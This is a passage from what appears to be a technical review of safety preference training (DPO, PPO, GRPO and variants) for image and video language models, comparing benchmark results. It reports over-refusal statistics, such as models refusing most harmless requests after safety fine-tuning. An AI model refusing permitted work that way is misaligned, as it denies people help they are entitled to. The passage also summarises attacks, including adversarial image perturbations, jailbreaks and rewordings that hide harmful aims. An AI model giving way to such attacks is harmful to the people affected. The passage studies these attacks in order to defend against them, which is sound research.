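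GPT-4 rated SafeDPO's responses the most helpful of all the methods compared, but human annotators rated them less helpful than those of the SFT model it started from. On 100 questions, five annotators gave SafeDPO 0.499 for helpfulness and 0.943 for safety, while the SFT model got 0.868 and 0.43. Some of that loss in helpfulness is unavoidable, since instructions for a crime can count as helpful. Kim and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4 rates safe responses higher even when it is asked only about helpfulness. GPT-4o may have a similar bias in the Safe RLHF-V comparison, but it can't be overwhelming, because the safest version of LLaVA-1.5 had the lowest helpfulness score in the table.

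### Safety as a margin in multi-objective DPO

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) leaves the pairs ordered by one quality and puts the other into the loss. Suppose the policy should maximize $w_h u + w_s s$, with weights that add up to 1, and that its implicit reward represents this total. To recover the helpfulness gap, which decided the label, MODPO subtracts the safety part from the reward margin $m$ and divides by $w_h$:

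$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{m - w_s\,(s^+ - s^-)}{w_h}\right)$$

With equal weights, at the start of training, when $m$ is zero, the factor $\sigma$ in the gradient is 0.73 if the more helpful response is also safer by 1 point, and 0.27 if it is less safe by 1 point. MODPO therefore learns faster from pairs in which the more helpful response is also safer.

MODPO's scaling factor is never negative, so when the more helpful response is harmful, training still makes it more likely relative to the safe one, only more slowly. SafeDPO instead swaps the pair so that the safe response is preferred. MODPO's derivation relies on judges sometimes giving the opposite label, which would pull the policy back. When each pair has only one label, that pull has to come from similar pairs with the opposite label.

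Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, used MODPO on text models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, with weights of 0.01 for helpfulness and 0.99 for safety. They left out MODPO's division by the helpfulness weight because it would have multiplied the gradients by 100. They first removed the models' existing safety training, then repeatedly generated new attacks, had automatic evaluators score the models' own responses, and trained on the resulting pairs. Safety on attack prompts improved by 41.2% over the starting models, and the models stayed about as helpful. The result was also 17.1% better than MODPO on a static dataset of about 70,000 human-labeled pairs.

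Both models in that last comparison used MODPO, so the result is better evidence about the data than about the loss. It is also unclear how much the 0.99 weight contributed. The chosen response in every pair was the more helpful one, and much of the improvement may have come from pairs where it was also safer.

### Refusing harmless requests

XSTest tests for over-refusal with harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill someone in a video game. MOSSBench uses images as well. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a basketball game with the instruction "Shoot!!". Ordinary tests of image understanding contain few such cases, so a model can keep its scores on them while refusing far more than it should.

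Preference training often increases over-refusal, but the size of the effect varies widely. In Kim and colleagues' study, DPO on harmlessness labels led to 4% over-refusal on XSTest, far below the earlier figures for Lee and colleagues' Tulu-2 (42.0%) and Cherednichenko and Klypa's eight models (31.7%). The studies use different models, data and judges, and they also define over-refusal differently, since Kim and colleagues include partial refusals. With ContraSafe-VL, over-refusal eventually fell as data was added, so more data doesn't always make the problem worse.

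Yousaf and colleagues examined whether the source of the training responses causes over-refusal. They trained LLaVA-CoT, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead of preference training. The original model refused 30.7% of harmless requests that look risky, and 58.1% of attacks on it succeeded. After SFT on VLGuard, a set of safe and unsafe questions about images, only 0.5% of attacks succeeded, but the model refused 97.4% of the harmless requests. SFT on two datasets with reasoning written by stronger models gave over-refusal rates of 71.7% and 59.6%.

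Yousaf and colleagues' explanation is that a model that imitates another model's responses also picks up that model's threshold for refusing. They had LLaVA-CoT write its own training responses instead, first guiding its reasoning about the danger and then its final answer. With the same prompts as the earlier dataset, this lowered over-refusal from 71.7% to 55.9% and attack success from 2.8% to 1.7%. The source of the responses therefore seems to explain part of the problem, but the model still refused far more than before training. The result fits the earlier evidence that a model's own responses make better preference pairs, though these experiments don't test DPO.

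### Superficial cues in the question

Safety fine-tuning can also cause over-refusal by teaching models superficial textual cues. *Safety Mirage* supports this mainly with tests of SFT on VLGuard, and also reports results for a model trained with PPO. In VLGuard, the word "what" appears in over 80% of the safe questions, and "share" appears only in unsafe ones.

After SFT, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 4.5% of VLGuard's safe questions, but it refused 91.8% of the same questions when they were reworded to begin with "Share". The original model refused 0.4% with either wording. Rewording also weakened refusals of unsafe questions. Attack success on these was 0.2% after SFT, and a single rewording that began with "What" raised it to 24.7%. Paraphrases without that word remained ineffective, so rewording alone doesn't explain the rise.

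Extending this to DPO is an inference. Both responses in a preference pair follow the same question, so a word in the question isn't enough to identify the better response. It can still correlate with refusals being chosen, and the policy could learn that correlation. The cue should be weaker in SPA-VL, where questions with "what" appear with refusals as well as answers. Text models trained with SFT, RLHF or DPO also show some evidence of shallow refusals. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) attributes those models' weakness against disguised requests to a lack of deeper reasoning about harm.

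*Safety Mirage* proposes unlearning as an alternative, which trains harmful behavior out of the model without showing it any refusals. One of its two methods, NPO, is essentially DPO with a rejected response and no chosen one. The other, RMU, scrambles the model's internal vectors for harmful requests. Over-refusal on the "Share" questions was only 11.7% with NPO and 7.6% with RMU. But RMU achieved its safety mostly by giving irrelevant answers, which made up 94% of its responses to unsafe questions. Someone who asks about feeding grapes to a dog would avoid bad advice but wouldn't be warned that grapes are toxic to dogs.

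### Refusing or explaining

Saha and colleagues illustrate the difference between a refusal and a useful safe response with the example of a user who says they are depressed and asks for ways to end their life. A reply that only cites policy avoids direct harm but leaves the user without support. A better reply declines, tells the user they aren't alone and gives a crisis line. If the policy refusal is the only kind of chosen response in the dataset, DPO doesn't train the model to prefer the better reply.

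For image questions, an explanation may also teach the model more than a stock refusal. The policy can make "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" more likely without recognizing anything in the image, because that response fits any image. But it has to use the image to predict the word "grapes" in "Those are grapes, which can poison dogs", unless the question already names the food. Explanations also vary from one prompt to the next, which makes it harder for the policy to satisfy many preference pairs by learning one phrase.

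The evidence that explanatory chosen responses reduce the conflict between safety and helpfulness is indirect. The safety labels in BeaverTails-V favor explanations over bare refusals, and DPO on them made Qwen2-VL both safer and more helpful. But both LLaVA models became less helpful when trained on the same data, so explanatory responses don't remove the conflict. Explanations are also longer than bare refusals, and the model may learn to write longer responses more readily than it learns the reasoning.

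One sensible design uses two preference pairs for the same prompt. Both prefer a warning with an explanation, the first over the harmful answer and the second over a bare refusal. SafeDPO would keep both pairs in that order, because the chosen response is safe in each. But the second pair should be left out when an explanation would itself reveal dangerous details, as it might for a question about a weapon. For those prompts, a short refusal is the better chosen response.

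## How well the training holds on image models

Many published results on safety DPO for image models come from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023. Before safety training, it complied with 98% of the harmful text requests in AdvBench, so almost any sensible training would have made it safer. Newer models, adversarial images and everyday hazards are harder tests.

### SPA-VL on LLaVA-1.5

Zhang and colleagues trained the model on SPA-VL with DPO and PPO. With 30,000 pairs, DPO reduced average attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 20.54% to 0.60% and the unsafe rate on HarmEval from 44.15% to zero. Attack success on MM-SafetyBench also fell for two other models of the time that started out safer, from 16.22% to 1.04% for InternLM-XComposer-7B and from 14.29% to 1.64% for QwenVL-Chat-7B.

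These results are weaker evidence about images than they seem. MM-SafetyBench presents each request in four ways: as text alone, with a generated picture, with an image of the key phrase, and with an image that combines the picture and the phrase. Before safety training, LLaVA complied with 34.52% of the text-only requests but only 7.74% to 22.62% of those with images, depending on the type of image. Text-only requests therefore produced 42% of the harmful responses, though they made up only a quarter of the test.

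All these rates are also far below the 72% that Liu and colleagues measured for the same model on the benchmark's most effective images. Zhang and colleagues mention using an "MM-Safety Prompt" from the benchmark. If this was the benchmark's standard instruction to refuse unsafe questions, the tests before and after training both gave the model help that users wouldn't normally provide.

### DPO against PPO

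The table compares the two methods as the number of pairs grows. HelpEval has 265 prompts that ask for opinions or for help with a task. GPT-4V compares the trained model's answers with its own, and the score is the trained model's win rate on prompts where both answers are safe.

| Pairs | Attack success, DPO | Attack success, PPO | HelpEval, DPO | HelpEval, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.94% | 19.94% | 24.12 | 19.00 |
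| 1,000 | 18.75% | 18.75% | 35.65 | 28.61 |
| 5,000 | 4.46% | 10.27% | 42.86 | 48.54 |
| 10,000 | 2.53% | 4.32% | 40.85 | 67.60 |
| 30,000 | 0.60% | 0.74% | 45.72 | 52.09 |
| 90,000 | 1.49% | 0.45% | 50.63 | 71.04 |

DPO made the model safer than the other method did when both used fewer pairs, but the two were level by 30,000 pairs. Tripling the data to 90,000 pairs raised DPO's harmful responses from 4 to 10 out of 672. That increase is too small to show that more data did harm, but it suggests that the last 60,000 pairs added no safety that this benchmark could detect.

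PPO finished well ahead of DPO on helpfulness, at 71.04 against 50.63. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reward model balances several goals better than DPO. That may be right, but PPO's score fell from 67.60 to 52.09 between 10,000 and 30,000 pairs before rising again, so a single run could be off by many points. After 90,000 pairs, both methods scored 70 on Anthropic-Helpful, a test with 100 text-only prompts.

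It is also hard to believe that a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA gave better answers than GPT-4V 71% of the time. The score may be inflated because GPT-4V was involved in labelling the training pairs.

### The cost in recognizing objects

DPO reduced LLaVA's general ability more than PPO did. After training on 30,000 pairs, the model's average score over eight tests of general ability fell from 65.0 to 63.0 with DPO and to 64.7 with PPO. The worst case was POPE, the object hallucination test, where DPO lowered the score by 7 points, more than twice PPO's loss. Using 90,000 pairs raised DPO's POPE score only slightly, from 78.59 to 80.28.

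DPO raised the score on one of the eight benchmarks, VizWiz, by three points. VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and many of the photographs don't contain the answer. A model that has become more cautious could therefore score higher without getting better at interpreting images.

Qwen2.5-VL, like LLaVA, can lose points on POPE after safety training. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, found that its 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions both lost about 4 points after training on SPA-VL. Training on their own data instead raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 85.17 to 89.93 after SFT and 90.13 after DPO. Training with DPO therefore doesn't have to weaken object recognition. Their data mixes safety prompts with general reasoning tasks, which may have protected this ability.

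The small safety gain from training the projector also looks unreliable. With DPO, the whole net gain came from images that combine a picture with a written phrase. With PPO, the number of harmful responses fell only from 6 to 5 overall, and it rose from 3 to 5 on those images.

### Images changed by an attacker

An attacker with a copy of the model can add a small optimized change to an image that makes a harmful answer more likely. Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, tested two such attacks on 200 harmful requests. One attack optimizes a separate image for each request, and the other uses a single pattern for all of them. They also tested jailbreaks that don't require access to the model, including text jailbreaks accompanied by an ordinary image.

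The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is its score on MM-Vet, a test of general skills with images.

| Training | Separate image per request | Single pattern | Text jailbreak with image | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 64.5% | 42.0% | 29.9 |
| SFT | 76.0% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 28.6 |
| DPO | 33.0% | 12.0% | 9.6% | 28.9 |
| DPO with adversarially trained reference | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 23.3 |
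| DPO with loss on changed images | 8.5% | 7.5% | 9.1% | 28.9 |
| Both parts | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 24.2 |

SFT barely helped against the attack that optimizes a separate image for each request. Simpler tests would not have revealed this weakness, since attack success was 0.5% after SFT and 0.7% after DPO when the jailbreak was just text written in an image. DPO's advantage on the optimized images may come partly from longer training, because DPO training used ten passes through the data and SFT used two.

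In their new method, Weng and colleagues first train a model to give the chosen response even when the image contains a change that favors the rejected one. They mix in ordinary questions and answers to preserve its general ability. This adversarially trained model then becomes the reference policy for DPO.

The other part changes the loss. The policy sees the altered image, $I + \delta$, while the reference policy sees the original:

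$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid I+\delta,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid I+\delta,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid I,x)}\right)$$

If the change raises the log-probability of the rejected response by 20 and doesn't affect the chosen one, the reward margin at beta 0.1 is −2 before any training. The loss is then 2.13 instead of 0.693, and the gradient weight is 0.88 instead of 0.5, so training gives more weight to the pairs where the attack succeeds. Both responses are still scored with the same two images, so the term with $Z$ cancels as it does in ordinary DPO. It would not cancel in a loss that compares two images.

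Changing only the loss function cut attack success from 33.0% to 8.5% and left the MM-Vet score the same as with ordinary DPO. The new reference policy was more effective against both optimized attacks but accounted for nearly all of the extra drop in MM-Vet score. This fits DPO's tendency to preserve damage already in the reference policy.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference policy. The runs that used it also had a beta of 0.01 instead of 0.1, half as many passes through the data, and an extra training stage on the chosen responses. A run with an ordinary SFT model as the reference, at the same beta, would show how much the adversarial training contributed.

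That missing run also matters for the text jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues argue that the new reference model is better at recognizing harmful meaning wherever it appears. But both its adversarial training and the changed loss altered only images, so the extra stage or the lower beta could explain the result equally well.

Results were more mixed on LLaVA-1.6-7B. Ordinary DPO alone reduced the success rate of the separate-image attack from 48.5% to 7.0%. The new reference alone reduced it to 8.5%, and the two parts together reduced it to zero. DPO also lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.1 to 38.3, and the full method lowered it only slightly further, to 37.6. But the full method harmed the model's ability to read text in images much more than DPO did. On OCRBench, the model answered 500 of 1,000 questions correctly before training, 489 after DPO and 433 after the full method.

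Some of the apparent loss of ability may be over-refusal. Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes the model more conservative. When choosing one of their settings, they tracked how often the model wrongly treated MM-Vet questions as harmful, but they didn't compare the finished models on an over-refusal benchmark such as MOSSBench.

Another version changed the model's internal vectors instead of the image. With both parts, it worked almost as well, with a 2.0% success rate for the separate-image attack. With the changed loss alone, attack success was 31.5%, hardly better than with ordinary DPO. To be useful, the changes made during training apparently need to resemble the ones an attacker would make.

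There is reason to be cautious about the rates near zero. Weng and colleagues used only one method to find harmful changes during training and left other methods to future work, so an attacker using a different method could well do better. The training set also had only 200 harmful pairs and 500 ordinary examples, and both the harmful training requests and the 200 test requests came from HarmBench.

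### Everyday hazards

Most safety pairs involve fairly obvious harm, such as fraud or weapons. SaLAD, a benchmark by Lou and colleagues, covers everyday hazards instead, with 1,070 unsafe cases and 943 safe ones. In one unsafe case, a user back from a two-day trip shares a photograph of watermelon that has been sitting out and asks whether to eat it. The model has to warn about the specific danger. It fails if it only refuses or if it ignores the risk.

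Lou and colleagues tested three kinds of safety training on 400 cases, half of them safe. Two used SFT, one on VLGuard, which has many short refusals, and the other on MIS, which has several images per question and includes reasoning in its answers. The third used DPO on 30,000 pairs from SPA-VL. They also tried instructing a model to refuse unsafe questions and explain why, without any training. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

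| Treatment | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, unsafe | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, safe | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unsafe | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, safe | InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, unsafe | InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 94.0 | 33.0 | 100.0 | 28.5 | 97.5 |
| VLGuard, SFT | 29.5 | 54.5 | 43.5 | 94.5 | 19.0 | 95.5 |
| MIS, SFT | 24.5 | 94.5 | 39.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 | 99.5 |
| SPA-VL, DPO | 41.0 | 100.0 | 35.0 | 100.0 | 42.5 | 99.0 |
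| Instruction only | 24.5 | 67.0 | 41.5 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 97.0 |

SPA-VL was the only dataset that helped on unsafe cases for all three models, and it didn't increase over-refusal. But after training, the models still missed more than half of the hazards. On two of the three models, a one-sentence instruction in the prompt worked better than training on 30,000 preference pairs. The instruction backfired on Llama, which began refusing safe requests and often refused unsafe ones without explaining the danger.

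Of the three datasets, VLGuard had the highest score on unsafe cases for Qwen and the lowest for InternVL, so the results depend heavily on the starting model. VLGuard's stock refusals were a particular problem for Llama, which answered only 54.5% of the safe questions acceptably. These results can't show whether DPO is better than SFT, because the datasets differ as well as the training methods, and the DPO run was light.

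Lou and colleagues think the models have learned about the dangers but fail to connect them with what is in the image. When they asked several models in text whether the relevant safety facts were true, the models answered more than 80% correctly. But this test was rather easy, because every statement was true, so a model that tended to answer "true" would score well.

Results from Xu and colleagues fit the idea that the benefits of SPA-VL don't extend far beyond the hazards it covers. They measured the share of responses that received the top safety score from GPT-5-mini. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SPA-VL raised this share from 63.90% to 90.17% on BeaverTails-V, but lowered it from 25.41% to 23.37% on MSSBench, where the image determines whether a request is safe. The 3-billion-parameter version improved on MSSBench, from 11.33% to 27.45%, but it started much lower.

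### Models that reason before answering

Some newer vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't reliably make them better at spotting hazards. Lou and colleagues found that R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored about 6 points lower than its base model on the full SaLAD benchmark. Mixed-R1, built on the same base model, scored almost 3 points higher.

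Reasoning creates a practical problem for DPO because the loss sums log-probabilities over both the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning has 400 tokens, the answer has 50, and training shifts each token's log-ratio by the same amount in the right direction, the reasoning accounts for 89% of the reward margin. The model could lower the loss on a preference pair almost entirely by writing more cautious reasoning, with little change to the answer that the user acts on.

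Safe reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer. When Yousaf and colleagues had LLaVA-CoT write its own training responses, guiding only the reasoning left attack success at 29.9%, about half the original rate. Guiding the final answer as well lowered it to 1.7%. The study compared only forms of SFT, so it doesn't show how DPO compares, but it suggests that preference pairs for reasoning models should contrast final answers as well as reasoning.

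Xu and colleagues made the direct comparison. Their models write a structured trace before answering, with steps for describing the image, assessing the risk and deciding how to respond. They call these steps "virtual tools", though each is only text. SFT on 6,000 examples teaches the format. They then run DPO on 18,654 pairs in which the rejected trace is a deliberately damaged version, for instance one that skips a necessary step.

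The alternative to DPO is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several responses to a prompt, another model scores them, and training favors those that score above the group's average. The table gives the share of Qwen2.5-VL's responses that received the top score for safety or helpfulness, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | 3B, safe | 3B, helpful | 7B, safe | 7B, helpful |
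|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.39% | 45.04% | 53.21% | 52.92% |
| SFT | 65.91% | 50.38% | 73.22% | 61.64% |
| SFT, then DPO | 70.77% | 58.00% | 77.04% | 73.20% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 81.74% | 65.61% | 84.43% | 76.14% |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 84.40% | 71.13% | 86.34% | 80.79% |

DPO raised safety by 4 to 5 points over SFT, while GRPO raised it by 11 to 16. DPO did more for helpfulness, raising it by 8 to 12 points. Running DPO before GRPO added 2 to 3 points of safety and about 5 points of helpfulness over GRPO alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is essential, which seems too strong for such a small safety gain, though the helpfulness gain is worthwhile.

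GRPO had some advantages in this comparison because its reward scored the safety and helpfulness of the model's own responses, which is close to what the benchmarks measure. The DPO pairs mainly taught the model to tell a good trace from a damaged one. Pairs made from the model's own safe and unsafe answers might have narrowed the gap, but Xu and colleagues didn't try them.

Results also depend on more than the choice of algorithm. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) also uses GRPO, and has the model reflect on unsafe attempts and correct them before learning from them. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter version reached 76.55% for safety, about the same as SFT followed by DPO, but only 47.11% for helpfulness. SFT on Think-in-Safety, a dataset with reasoning from a stronger model, reached 80.97% for safety without any preference training, but reduced the average score on general tests by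 9 points.

*SafeGRPO* moves further from preference pairs by scoring responses with fixed rules. The rules check the risk labels, the format of the response, and whether the model's behavior matches its labels. The dataset marks separately whether the image and the text are risky, which an ordinary preference label doesn't show.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide*, still use preference pairs but compare reasoning steps instead of whole responses. Their example is a photograph of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner with a request to follow instructions that use both. If the model overlooks the toxic gas that mixing them would release and starts working out quantities, the answer will be dangerous even if every later step is correct. DPO on complete responses gives no special weight to the step where the reasoning went wrong.

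Their method, SRPO, takes the reasoning up to some step, $s$, and samples continuations until it has one that ends in the right answer, $c^+$, and one that doesn't, $c^-$. The loss for that step is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = -k \log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(c^+ \mid I,x,s) - \log \pi_\theta(c^- \mid I,x,s)\big)$$

where $k$ sets its strength. Repeating this at every step gives the model many comparisons that start from the same point. There is no reference policy, but an SFT loss on a reference line of reasoning helps to keep the model anchored. The method locates mistakes only roughly, because each continuation runs all the way to the answer. A continuation with a bad step that recovers in time still counts as a good one.

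SRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's safety rate on VLSBench from 20.45% to 67.43%. Cai and colleagues report that it beat SFT, DPO and ORPO on all six benchmarks they used. However, SRPO trained the model on the reference reasoning as well as the contrasting continuations, while DPO used only pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning. Comparing SRPO with DPO plus an SFT loss would have been fairer.

Better reasoning can't help if the model has to guess what the user wants. With the same photograph, "follow the instructions on the labels" could mean using one product or both. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends SRPO so that the model asks a question when it is uncertain and the situation looks risky. Its dataset has 3,912 examples, each with one user reply that makes the request safe and another that makes it dangerous. For Qwen2.5-VL, the average safety score over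 five benchmarks rose from SRPO's 76.18 to 82.77, and over-refusal on MOSSBench fell from 38.4% to 19.7%. Developers could also put clarifying questions into ordinary DPO data as chosen responses, because pairs that offer only an answer and a refusal don't show the model that it can ask.

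## Preference pairs for video

A photograph shows one moment, so a model often has to guess what happened before and after. A video can show this, but the model has to follow the order of events to use it. If a clip shows someone picking grapes out of a dog's bowl, the reversed clip shows the person putting them in. Both clips contain the same frames, but the question "Can my dog eat from this bowl now?" has opposite answers.

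DPO works the same way for video as for images, with the video replacing the image in all four log-probabilities. The difficulties are in what the model receives as input and how developers build the preference pairs.

### From one image to many frames

Most models treat a video as a series of still images. At 576 patches per frame, 16 frames would fill 9,216 positions in the prompt, so developers usually sample few frames, compress each one, or both. If a model takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, the frames are 37.5 seconds apart, and an event lasting five seconds has a 13% chance of appearing in any of them.

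*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) tested five leading models on videos with harmful material inserted as full frames or small corner patches. In most cases, the models failed to mention the material more than 90% of the time, even when it was visible in every frame. The paper attributes these failures to sparse sampling, heavy compression, and weak use of visual information while the model writes. Preference training can help with the last of these, but updating the language model cannot recover frames that the software never sampled.

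More frames don't necessarily make a model safer. In *Video-SafetyBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B innocent-sounding questions about harmful videos. The attack success rate rose from 66.9% with one frame to 77.2% with 64. Most of the risk was already present with a single frame, probably because each video was made by generating an image of its subject and then animating it. The benchmark is a weak test of harm that depends on the order of events.

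Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Evaluation to Defense*, tried to separate the effect of the number of frames from the effect of their content. When they stretched still images into videos, varying the number of sampled frames from 1 to 60 hardly affected safety. With real videos, VideoLLaMA3-7B responded safely 55.6% of the time when it saw only the middle frame and 33.4% when it saw nine frames. They attribute the drop to richer harmful content. It may also be that a model with one frame often can't tell what the question refers to and gives a vague answer, which counts as safe.

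### How much earlier safety training carries over

The argument for video-specific training is that safety learned from text and still images doesn't fully carry over to video. Sun and colleagues tested 21 models on harmful questions with and without the matching harmful videos. Adding the video reduced the share of safe responses by an average of 34.2% in relative terms. The share fell from 98.4% to 73.0% for GPT-4o and from 88.2% to 31.2% for VideoLLaMA3-7B.

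VideoLLaMA3-7B did almost as badly when harmful questions were paired with harmless videos, at 34.7%. Most of its drop therefore seems to come from having any video in the prompt, although Sun and colleagues conclude that harmful content is the main threat. The comparison is rough because the harmless videos came with different questions.

Some evidence also points against a general loss of safety. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) found that adding video hardly weakened closed models' refusals of harmful text, while open models varied widely. Its harmful instructions did not depend on the video, whereas Sun and colleagues generated questions about each video. This difference may explain why the two studies got different results for closed models.

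The gap is clearer when the question sounds harmless. Liu and colleagues paired each of 1,132 videos with an openly harmful question and a version that replaced the harmful words with a phrase like "the device shown in the video". Across 24 models, the average attack success rate was 39.1% for the openly harmful questions and 67.2% for the reworded ones.

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar but smaller gap in six open models, and asked whether the models had failed to understand the videos. The models labelled the content correctly 81% to 96% of the time, yet they gave harmful responses to 48.33% of the innocent-sounding questions about harmful videos. The team also measured how closely each model's internal vectors matched those typical of refusals. In all six models, harmful text alone produced a stronger match than a harmful video with an innocent-sounding question.

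However, a model that labels videos correctly may not fully understand them. *HarmVideoBench* (2026) tests whether models understand why a video is harmful, and some of its questions require outside knowledge. The base model for its method averaged only 61.7%.

DPO on still images can make a model's responses to videos much safer. Sun and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with DPO on SPA-VL, which contains no videos. When both the question and the video were harmful, 86.9% of its responses were safe, compared with 57.3% for the original model. The wording of these questions also reveals the harm, so the result doesn't show that the model learned to recognize danger in videos.

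### How SafeVid builds its pairs

SafeVid, by Wang and colleagues, is the main attempt to build safety preference pairs from videos. Its training set, SafeVid-350K, has about 350,000 pairs.

The team started with InternVid, a large collection of captioned YouTube videos, and removed those with captions of ten words or fewer. GPT-4 used the captions to sort the rest into 30 scene types, such as forest, laboratory and fighting game. Within each type, the team kept the videos whose vectors were closest to the average, leaving 12,377. This gives a balanced set of typical scenes, but it probably excludes many unusual events, including accidents.

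LLaVA-NeXT-Video, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 each described every video. GPT-4 merged the three descriptions, resolving contradictions and removing details that looked invented. Gemini 2.0 Pro then received the merged description, the scene type and the definition of one kind of failure, such as hate speech or copyright infringement. It wrote three questions likely to provoke that failure and picked the best. Each video has about 28 questions, some of which target honesty or helpfulness instead of harm.

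Each rejected response is the answer LLaVA-NeXT-Video generated from the video and the question. The published procedure doesn't include a check that this answer is unsafe. On similar test questions, LLaVA responded safely 54% of the time, so many pairs probably contrast two safe responses, as in SPA-VL.

GPT-4 wrote the chosen response from the question, the description and the rejected response. It was instructed to put safety first, rely only on the description, and give explanations and safer alternatives instead of simple refusals.

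GPT-4 therefore had no access to the video. If the description states only that someone "adds fruit to a dog's bowl", GPT-4's response can advise checking whether the fruit is safe, but it can't warn about grapes. If LLaVA's response did warn about the grapes, DPO would make that more precise warning less likely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate descriptions and may miss subtle visual cues that unfold over time. A video dataset is most needed for these cases.

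A model trained on these pairs can also learn two familiar shortcuts. It can learn to prefer GPT-4's style, because GPT-4 wrote every chosen response and LLaVA wrote every rejected one, and it can learn to rely on the questions' risky wording instead of the video.

### Results

Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO, using the same beta and learning rate as SPA-VL. They tested both models on SafeVidBench, which has 1,380 base questions and 1,380 harder versions that people wrote to hide the harmful aim, for example inside a story. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on these two sets and four other tests.

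| Test | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, before | After | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVidBench, base | 53.99 | 96.38 | 77.03 | 95.87 |
| SafeVidBench, harder | 46.23 | 85.94 | 59.78 | 89.78 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture with phrase | 42.02 | 74.31 | 68.23 | 81.93 |
| JailBreakV, 280 image jailbreaks | 30.36 | 51.07 | 66.07 | 91.79 |
| HarmEval, 550 text questions | 74.73 | 94.00 | 86.18 | 94.55 |
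| StrongReject, text jailbreaks | 0.96 | 22.68 | 77.32 | 99.68 |

(This HarmEval is a different test from the one in SPA-VL.)

On SafeVidBench, LLaVA gained 42.39 points on the base set and 39.71 on the harder one, while Qwen gained 18.84 and 30.00. LLaVA had more room to improve, and it might also have benefited from training against its own mistakes, since the rejected responses came from it. Training removed 92% of LLaVA's unsafe responses and 82% of Qwen's on the base set, and about three quarters of each model's on the harder set. Because these proportions are similar, any advantage from using LLaVA's own responses is small. The pairs also work for Qwen, which didn't write the rejected responses.

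The improvements also extended to images and text, so the models didn't just memorize how to answer questions about videos. But they were uneven. After training, LLaVA still gave unsafe responses to 77% of the StrongReject prompts, while Qwen did so for almost none. The models would also be expected to improve on text-only tests if they had learned mainly from the wording of the questions. Training on the same pairs without the videos would show how much the videos contributed.

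### How much SafeVidBench can show

SafeVidBench shares no videos or questions with the training data, but Wang and colleagues built its base set in much the same way, with the same scene types and kinds of harm. The harder set is better evidence because people rewrote its questions, though they kept the original harmful aims.

GPT-4o, which judged the responses, rated only 55.34% of its own as safe on the base set, compared with 77.03% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Yet GPT-4o was safer than Qwen on two other video benchmarks, one from Sun and colleagues and the other Video-SafetyBench, where attack success with openly harmful questions was 14.8% for GPT-4o and 35.2% for Qwen. SafeVidBench may reward something that those benchmarks don't, such as an explicit warning, which models learn to give from the chosen responses.

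GPT-4o can also be too strict. When Liu and colleagues compared it with human raters on other video responses, it matched their judgments 88.2% of the time but flagged as harmful 19.7% of the responses that people considered harmless. If it flags ambiguous answers, part of the gain could come from clearer wording. This is unlikely to explain a rise of 40 points, but it makes small differences between models unreliable.

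Wang and colleagues report helpfulness on the two jailbreak benchmarks, which leaves open how often the trained models refuse harmless questions about videos.

They also tested general ability on MMBench-Video and described the losses as minimal. The average reasoning score fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for LLaVA and from 1.31 to 1.24 for Qwen. Perception rose from 0.975 to 1.11 for LLaVA and fell from 1.3125 to 1.2725 for Qwen. But the perception average includes a hallucination category in which both models improved a lot. If it is a simple average of its four categories, the other three combined fell by about 6% for LLaVA and 13% for Qwen, so the losses are larger than the averages suggest.

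Training on more data made the models safer. Using 10% to 20% of the pairs raised the base score substantially, while the harder set and MM-SafetyBench benefited more from the remaining pairs. As with SPA-VL, some of the improvement may come from the extra updates.

### DPO compared with other training on video

*SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with SFT on Qwen2-VL-7B, a comparison SafeVid doesn't make. It uses 3,000 text examples, two thirds of them harmful, and tests training on the text alone and on the text with synthetic video.

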